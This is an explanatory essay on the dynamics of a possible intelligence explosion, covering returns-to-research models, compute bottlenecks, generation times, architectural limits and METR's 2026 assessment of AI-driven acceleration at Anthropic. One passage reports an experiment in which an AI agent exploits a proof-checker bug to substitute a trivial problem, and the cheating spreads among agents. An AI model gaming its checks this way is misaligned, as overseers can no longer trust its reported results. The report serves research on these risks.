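Suppose an AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. One AI needs two months to write them, and the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months, and if the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor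 of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

The returns to research, r, express this as a single number. When cumulative research effort doubles once, software efficiency doubles r times. If S is the level of the software and R is all the research done so far, then

$$R \propto S^{1/r}$$

Doubling S multiplies R by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and the amount it can do is proportional to S, the workforce has doubled in the meantime. The length of each doubling, D, therefore changes like this:

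$$\frac{D_{n+1}}{D_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When r is 1.4, each takes 82 percent as long as the last, and when r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer. With a first doubling of six months, the times in months are:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
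| Fourth | 14.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Total for five | 59 | 30 | 21 |
| Total for ten | 321 | 60 | 29 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient, and the slowest case takes less than three times as long as the fastest to reach that point. But ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take 27 years in the slowest case and less than two and a half in the fastest.

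The starting speed matters too. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly the doubling time Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025, when humans were doing most of the research. They guess that full automation would quickly cut it to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, every figure in the table shrinks by a factor of six, and five doublings take about ten months even when r is 0.7. Eth and Davidson call that case a "fizzle", but it would leave very little time to repair anything in the first year.

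Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the range of plausible values extends below 1. The data also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the improvement attributed to software may have come from more hardware.

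Chan and colleagues use averages of the later estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a repair that took 128 days, as OpenAI's did, would last as long as three and a half years of progress at today's pace. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Their version of the model also includes another number, λ, for how much more research gets done when more researchers work at the same time.

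Chan and colleagues' value for λ, 1.4, looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would produce about 2.6 times as much research, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work they expect. Ord's version of the same model caps λ at 1. The explosion still happens with a lower λ, but society has longer to notice it. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and nearly four years when λ is 0.5.

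The model is also a simplification. Ord points out that if S measures efficiency, the result is a "labour explosion", with more and more researchers who are no cleverer than before. Real developers could also make the AI more intelligent, so the model may underestimate the acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not match one genius.

### Why does the model reach infinity?

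When r is 1.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 33 months:

$$\frac{6}{1 - 0.82} \approx 33$$

Any constant r above 1 gives a finite total like this. Calculus gives the same result, because under the model's assumptions S grows at a rate proportional to $S^{2-1/r}$, and S reaches infinity in a finite time when that exponent is greater than 1.

No real system can do this because a fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount of useful work, however good the software is. As software nears that limit, r has to fall, and once it drops below 1, progress starts to slow. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human ability. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the cleverest thing possible.

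The date of the singularity is therefore a poor guide to what would happen, and the number of doublings before r falls below 1 is more useful. If r stays at 1.4 for ten doublings and then collapses, the software still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in 29 months, less than five months before the model would have reached infinity.

Burtsev also finds that an explosive phase can be temporary. As a line of research runs out of good ideas, the reproduction number falls below 1, though a new scientific approach could raise it again. Ord adds that the process might stop well short of any limit on intelligence itself. Even the best possible neural network may use its hardware poorly, or the available training data may lack information the AI needs. Two explosions that start in different ways could therefore end at very different levels.

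Sometimes an infinite value is possible. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable at a narrow task, that time would be infinite, but its success rate would only be 100 percent, and it could still be bad at everything else.

### What if some of the research still needs people?

The returns model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Suppose instead that AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest. If the researchers who used to do everything now work only on that remaining tenth, they can finish it ten times as fast, so the whole process runs at most ten times faster, even with unlimited copies of the AI.

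| Share of work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up in this calculation comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating half of all research tasks would at most double the pace, while going from 90 to 99 percent would allow another tenfold increase. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence of what full automation would do. But these are upper limits, and they assume that researchers can move easily between tasks, which is often untrue.

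This may help explain a disagreement that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes. Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of the loop Good had in mind. Others compare it to replacing paper with digital spreadsheets, a useful but ordinary change. Both views could be right at different times, since the same tools would have ordinary effects until they covered nearly all of the work.

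Human bottlenecks don't necessarily prevent an explosion. Davidson and several economists found that AI progress could in principle still accelerate explosively if automation spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research. In effect, the share of research done by humans would have to keep shrinking fast enough to raise the limit on progress before progress reached it. Chan and colleagues cite this result but say nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

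### What if computing power runs short?

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the workforce grows enormously while the hardware stays the same, so it matters whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists would ask whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, as buses and trains can for many journeys. Complements are useful mainly together, so extra drivers don't help a bus company unless it also gets more buses.

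Economists often describe this with the following formula, in which L is labour, K is compute, Y is the amount of research done and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, with L and K both equal to 1. Compute then stays fixed while labour grows:

| Relationship | ρ | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
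|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good substitutes | 0.5 | 30 times | No limit |
| In between | 0 | 10 times | No limit |
| Weak complements | −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| Strong complements | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

(When ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(LK).) If labour and compute are strong complements, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the pace of research. If they are weak complements, research could still become up to 32 times faster, so complementarity alone doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.

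A compute bottleneck also raises the returns needed for an explosion. In the "in between" case, doubling the workforce increases research by only about 41 percent. If r measures the returns to all research inputs together, each doubling of software then takes $2^{1/r - 1/2}$ times as long as the last, so r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. With r at 1.4, which gave an explosion without the bottleneck, each doubling would take 16 percent longer than the last.

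Better software may loosen the bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If the computing power needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as the software improves, the same chips can run more and more experiments, and the bottleneck would no longer prevent an intelligence explosion. That doesn't work if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the newest models. Developers would use the better software to train larger models, so the experiments would have to grow too, and the chips could run no more of them than before. The evidence is mixed on which of these is closer to the truth.

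### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The returns model also treats progress as continuous, with every small improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to build, test and deploy an improved AI before it can help with research. Ord calls this delay the generation time. Training runs alone can last three months or more for the most advanced models.

Ord compares an intelligence explosion to the squeal a microphone makes when it is too close to its speaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone before it gets louder again. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. People barely notice steps that short, so they can treat the sound as continuous, but an AI developer can't ignore steps that last for months.

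A singularity is impossible if every generation of AI takes the same amount of time. Suppose an AI's capability starts at 2 and squares every six months. It reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. After five years it has 309 digits. That is far more growth than anybody expects, but it is still finite, because only ten generations fit into five years and each adds a finite amount.

To reach infinity by a definite date, the system has to go through infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, but if the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the total passes ten years after about 12,000 generations and eventually passes any date you choose.

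Ord proves that a singularity occurs in his model exactly when two conditions hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Here $T_n$ is the length of the nth generation and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it brings. A singularity requires both that all the generations fit into a finite time and that the total improvement grow without limit. Enormous improvements don't produce one if the generations shorten too slowly. Small and even shrinking improvements can, provided their total still grows without limit and the generations shorten fast enough.

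Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could keep shortening the time between AI generations by using some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish each run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to use for a larger model. Eth and Davidson therefore think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could also keep improving a model after its main training run, though nobody knows how far this can go.

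Ord thinks generation times will eventually reach a minimum. Some parts of the loop already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but those improvements soon run out if the model itself never changes. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. A minimum generation time makes a true singularity unlikely, although a developer whose loop takes many months might still shorten it a great deal before reaching that minimum.

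Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. More research effort can speed up the gains, but over one development cycle it can't multiply them by more than the reproduction number. If that number is 2 and a cycle lasts six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however many AI researchers there are. To go faster, the developer has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

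### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Economic models of self-improvement usually assume, as the returns model does, that capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. In those models, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that under other formulas, growth can be faster than exponential without leading to one.

Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, with the rate continuing to rise in the same way. This is faster than exponential growth, because in exponential growth the percentage stays the same. Ord describes the curve as

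$$A(t) = A_0\,e^{0.05t^2}$$

where t is the time in months. After one year capability has grown about 1,300-fold, and after two years about three trillion-fold. But there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

In continuous models, this kind of growth needs fairly special conditions. It could happen if every AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord gives the equation

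$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\log A$$

where A is the number of AI researchers. The logarithm grows so slowly that the result is much faster than exponential without reaching infinity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation for that reason.

Once a model includes a realistic generation time, growth of this kind needs no special conditions. It happens whenever the returns are strong enough but the generations can't shrink to nothing. Ord suggests that a real explosion might go through several phases:

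1. Humans do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. The AI approaches some other limit, and progress levels off.

For example, suppose each generation doubles the AI's capability, and the generation time falls from a year to a month before it stops falling. Capability would then grow about 4,000-fold a year until something else held it back. This would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it would easily count as an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

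Such a process would also be hard to recognise in its early stages. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the curve's whole future course, so a few years of data aren't enough to tell, and measurements of AI capability are rough anyway. According to Ord, evidence that returns are above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, but limited. He thinks frontier developers should perhaps have to report their generation times, which are much easier to measure than intelligence.

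Progress also would not have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace. A company that now releases a new model every six months would release one every 18 days. An organisation that takes 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw, the median in Verizon's data, would see two new models released before it had finished.

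## Do current AI architectures make an intelligence explosion likely?

The returns model would apply to any system that can do AI research, whatever its architecture. Current systems are large language models, which have some features that would speed up a self-improvement loop and others that would slow it down.

A developer first trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, to predict text in an enormous collection of human writing. The developer then trains the model further in several rounds, many of which use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that this later training has started to use as much computing power as the initial run, and even more. Finally, the developer freezes the model's weights and runs many copies of it as agents.

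The report also describes a fairly broad consensus that this recipe isn't enough for human-level AI. The missing pieces include a lasting working memory, the ability to keep learning, and reliable decisions in changing surroundings. Many researchers are trying to add these to the existing design, so an argument about what language models can't do may stop applying once someone adds the right component.

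### What would speed the loop up?

AI research is well suited to automation because feedback comes quickly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovers algorithms. Its discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. This is a case of AI speeding up AI development, but the effect is small. It would take about 69 such improvements to halve the training time.

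The ability to copy AI is a bigger advantage. Keeping up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if AI could do their work, a company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other jobs. The copies would also start with everything the original had in memory, and they could share what they learned afterwards much faster than people can.

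If one copy of an AI can't do a task, a million copies usually can't either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two effects of better AI separately. In its model, a 1 percent improvement in the technology raises the amount of research that AI can do on each chip by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. If μ were zero, the remaining human tasks would limit the speed-up no matter how many copies there were.

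Developers can also make some gains without another long training run, by training an existing model further and letting it think for longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which use this approach, was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in computing power for initial training. But longer thinking uses more chips every time the model runs, and an AI laboratory also needs those chips for experiments.

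### How does a system know that it has improved?

Every self-improvement loop needs a way to tell better versions from worse ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that the reliability of this check limits nearly everything else. It ranks these checks, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Methods with stronger checks have shown stronger self-improvement.

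Language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes they make a right answer worse when they try. In a study of literary translation, repeated revision mainly improved style and fluency. It improved accuracy much less, because each model tended to pull the text towards its own way of writing. Most new systems use a test, a search or some other external signal, which makes them less autonomous but more reliable.

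Chen and colleagues distinguish this bounded improvement, in which the system works towards a fixed outside standard, from open-ended improvement, in which it also changes the standard. Almost all the papers are about bounded improvement. This is some evidence that published methods are far from a runaway loop, but it is weak evidence about the leading companies' methods, because they publish only part of their work.

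A check can also fail because the system finds a way around it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents held a simulated mathematics conference and tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

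This problem probably wouldn't prevent a fast loop in every area. Developers can fairly easily measure whether a new method trains the same model with less compute. Measuring whether a model is generally more intelligent than any human is much harder, and nobody has a practical test for that yet. Safety is also hard to measure. A loop could therefore improve efficiency quickly while the developers had little idea what was happening to alignment.

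Someone also has to decide which problems deserve attention, which a proof checker can't do because it only confirms answers. Chen and colleagues think this choice is harder to automate than checking, and their ranking of checks doesn't solve that difficulty.

### What do models learn from their own work?

A year of failed experiments usually makes a human a better researcher, but it doesn't improve an AI agent with frozen weights unless the agent keeps notes. Developers get around this by giving agents files, searchable memories and libraries of useful programs, all of which can grow indefinitely. Some experimental systems also adjust their weights during use. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but the system builds up no knowledge of how to do research.

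Most lasting learning therefore happens in batches, when a developer trains the next model on what the last one produced. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in roughly this way. It searched for better moves than its network first suggested, trained the network on the results, and repeated the process. This is harder with language models because most of their work has no final score, and naive training on a model's own output can make the next model worse. But if developers can select the good output, each new generation could start with the experience of millions of copies, a more complete transfer than any human profession can achieve.

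Frozen weights slow self-improvement mainly because each round has to wait for the next training run. They also make safety testing more reliable, because the weights testers examine are the ones that get deployed. If a model kept learning after deployment, it could improve without that wait, and its weights would no longer match the ones tested.

### Can more researchers replace more chips?

How much a chip shortage would hold back a huge AI workforce depends on whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

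Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two can easily replace each other, a company should respond by buying a lot more computation per employee. If it needs them in fairly fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly move. The equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

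where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. Values above 1 mean that compute and labour are substitutes, and values below 1 mean that they are complements. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples. If σ is 0.5, it rises by only 41 percent.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ in two ways:

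| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---:|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments close to the size of the newest models | −0.10 | Near-perfect complements |

(A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The results conflict because the newest models' computing needs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth while the newest model needs 100 times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times more. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on computation. If researchers just need computation, the company has shifted its spending towards something that became cheaper, so computation must be a good substitute for staff. If they need full-size experiments, the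 company has spent more on something that became more expensive, presumably because it couldn't do without it.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software intelligence explosion is possible if compute and labour are substitutes and the returns to research are high enough. If compute and labour are complements, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. That would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

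Neither estimate deserves much weight. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of their training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the version with full-size experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who aren't researchers.

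The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, their estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two complements. They describe the result as qualitatively similar across their checks, but this check reverses it. The difference may not be large in practice. With the formula and equal starting weights from the previous section, a σ of 0.89 would still let unlimited labour speed up research by a factor of about 300, whereas a σ near zero would allow almost no speed-up.

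The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the normal size and predict the result at full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. A fixed multiple doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers keep getting better at such predictions, the multiple keeps rising and chips limit research less.

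Running AI researchers, carrying out their experiments and training new models also compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate uses of compute, and a shortage of compute for any of them could hold back progress. A company that uses more of its chips to run AI researchers has fewer left for their experiments.

### Why do some improvements appear only at scale?

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas look unimpressive in them. Gundlach and colleagues found signs of this when they tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance.

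Most of the changes helped very little. Together they made the models only 7.9 times as efficient, much less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Adding rough estimates from other research for things that couldn't be tested still left the total below 100 times.

Two changes became more valuable as models grew. The larger was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one, and the gap kept widening in the extrapolation to larger budgets. The other was a correction to the way developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training data. At the scale of 2023's models, the reconstruction looks like this:

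| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---:|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| The other changes included | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

Measured in doublings, the top two rows account for 88 percent of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, small errors in the extrapolation or many untested improvements could explain the gap.

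This is another reason to doubt the estimates of r, which may count gains from more hardware as gains from software. An old idea can become more valuable when somebody buys more chips. A software intelligence explosion adds no chips, so these gains would stop, and the returns to research would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

Even the measured speed of progress depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A forecaster who measures against LSTMs could therefore report exponential progress in algorithms even if nobody had invented anything since the series began.

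An AI research workforce that ran only small experiments could also miss the next algorithm like the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size. Such an algorithm might even do worse than its rivals at small sizes and overtake them only at larger ones. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage from the trend across several model sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters (essentially weights), which is tiny by current standards. They knew which idea to examine, which helped a lot, but their result suggests that careful AI researchers could find some scale-dependent improvements without a full-size experiment.

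The study also extends a trend from such small models to the largest budgets of 2023, which is risky, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the improvements since 2023, the parts of AI development that have changed most.

The evidence suggests that a software-only explosion is less likely with today's architecture than the central estimates of r imply. But developers are also adding hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending on chips by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 every year, so progress can be very fast without an explosion until chip purchases slow. If many algorithmic gains depend on scale, that slowdown would slow algorithmic progress too.

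### Do language models have a ceiling?

Some sceptics think the current design has a more basic flaw than a shortage of chips. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led Meta's AI research for many years, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about the physical world. He favours systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world they observe. He has also argued that a model which writes one word at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each step has an independent chance *e* of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

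$$P = (1-e)^n$$

A model that makes one mistake per thousand steps would complete a thousand-step task about 37 percent of the time and a ten-thousand-step task almost never.

The argument about accumulating mistakes has not held up well. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements that include a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Work this long would almost certainly fail if mistakes couldn't be undone. Agents can run the program, see that it fails and try again, so the formula's assumption that mistakes are unrecoverable doesn't hold here. But these achievements are in mathematics and programming, where mistakes are easy to check for, so they are much weaker evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world.

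François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's summary, in which Chollet claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He argues that people's surroundings now limit what they can achieve more than their brains do, so making one mind cleverer would leave those limits in place.

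In a later interview (AI Podcast Clips, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*), Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real. Using science as his main example, he argues that it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

The essay annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no problem-solving method beats brute-force search on random problems. Aaronson calls this trivial and useless as a guide to the limits of AI, because the problems people care about have patterns that an intelligent system can exploit. He also objects to Chollet's claim that extremely intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, pointing to Newton, Einstein and von Neumann.

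Chollet's best-known test of AI is the ARC-AGI series. In the early versions, a system sees a few examples of an unfamiliar puzzle made of coloured grids and must work out the rule. Memorised facts are little use, and language models did very badly for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached roughly human level on the original version, using a great deal of computation per puzzle. The organisers responded with harder versions, and newer models have made rapid progress on those as well.

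This record is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen. It doesn't refute the claim about bottlenecks, since a system that learns a puzzle's rule in minutes can still have to wait three months for a training run. But that claim leaves open when a bottleneck will appear, and one that appeared only after a thousandfold improvement would be little help to society.

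Genewein and colleagues describe another possible ceiling, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern language model on as much text as today's models get, but with all of it reflecting science before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the concepts it needed, such as calculus and universal gravitation. If they are right, today's models may be learning to use human ideas extremely well without being able to invent fundamental new ones. Rapidly rising benchmark scores would then be weak evidence of progress beyond human knowledge.

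That is a thought experiment, and no human working alone would have got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. How much the barrier would matter for AI research depends on where progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes, and AI systems can probably find plenty of those with the concepts they already have. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains to two shifts, which suggests that the loop would sometimes need an idea as good as the transformer.

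### What if a different design replaces language models?

AI could keep advancing even if language models reach a limit. Genewein and colleagues consider three routes to superintelligence other than making current systems larger: a new kind of architecture, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive self-improvement. A developer could follow several at once. Language models that never became superintelligent might still do much of the research that leads to their replacement.

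The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks a replacement for language models could cause a much more sudden takeoff than language models would. He takes seriously an old scenario in which a small team builds an unimpressive system that improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Most AI safety researchers now regard this scenario as extremely unlikely or already disproved. He estimates that more than 95 percent of them picture a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

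Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. He thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go far beyond it. He expects superintelligence to come from a "brain-like" design that learns for itself, and he cites the human brain as evidence that such a design exists. The brain's one basic design, which has to fit into a fairly small genome, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these.

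He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained and run on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, the shortage of chips for large experiments would hardly matter. The system also wouldn't need a separate training project for every job, because it could learn each job much as a person does. A company could go from a promising prototype to a very capable system before many outsiders noticed the prototype.

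One objection is that somebody would probably have found such a powerful method already, or at least a weaker version that was still profitable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives a few examples of simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, which are weak evidence about brains. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding a simple learning algorithm that explains human intelligence, and there may not be one. Developers could also combine a brain-like method with language models, and the combination might improve more gradually than Byrnes expects.

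His prediction depends heavily on a guess about how the brain works, and it would be unwise to treat it as the most likely outcome. Even so, it makes slow progress in language models less reassuring. A five-year stall in those models would tell us very little about how quickly a different design could improve once somebody found it. Experience with chatbots might not help much in fixing the new design's flaws. Governments that watched for danger by counting chips in large data centres could also miss a project that needed only a few chips.

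## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

Researchers can use arguments about architecture and compute to predict how strong a self-improvement loop could become. An AI company's internal records should show how strong the loop already is, but companies rarely let outsiders see them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave access to METR, one of the two organisations that had studied OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI. Some forecasters now expect an intelligence explosion sooner, while others think METR's findings have a more ordinary explanation.

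### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient training had become. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

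The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks progress on benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team holds this view, though some members disagreed. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because progress depends heavily on compute and research gets harder as it goes on. Something else would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

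METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. The 80 percent refers only to the extra progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the extra progress is 0.9, and AI contributes 80 percent of that, or 0.72. This is about 38 percent of Anthropic's current progress.

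AI mostly assists human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI makes few fully autonomous contributions so far, but METR saw signs that such contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

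### How far can outsiders trust the estimate?

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish says it did so because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. Although that concern is reasonable, the redactions mean outsiders can examine the change in the scores but not METR's reasons for attributing it to AI.

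The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

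In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration measured by AECI might be limited to tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Progress on "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define, could be slower. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

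If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, that period is a misleading baseline, and a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

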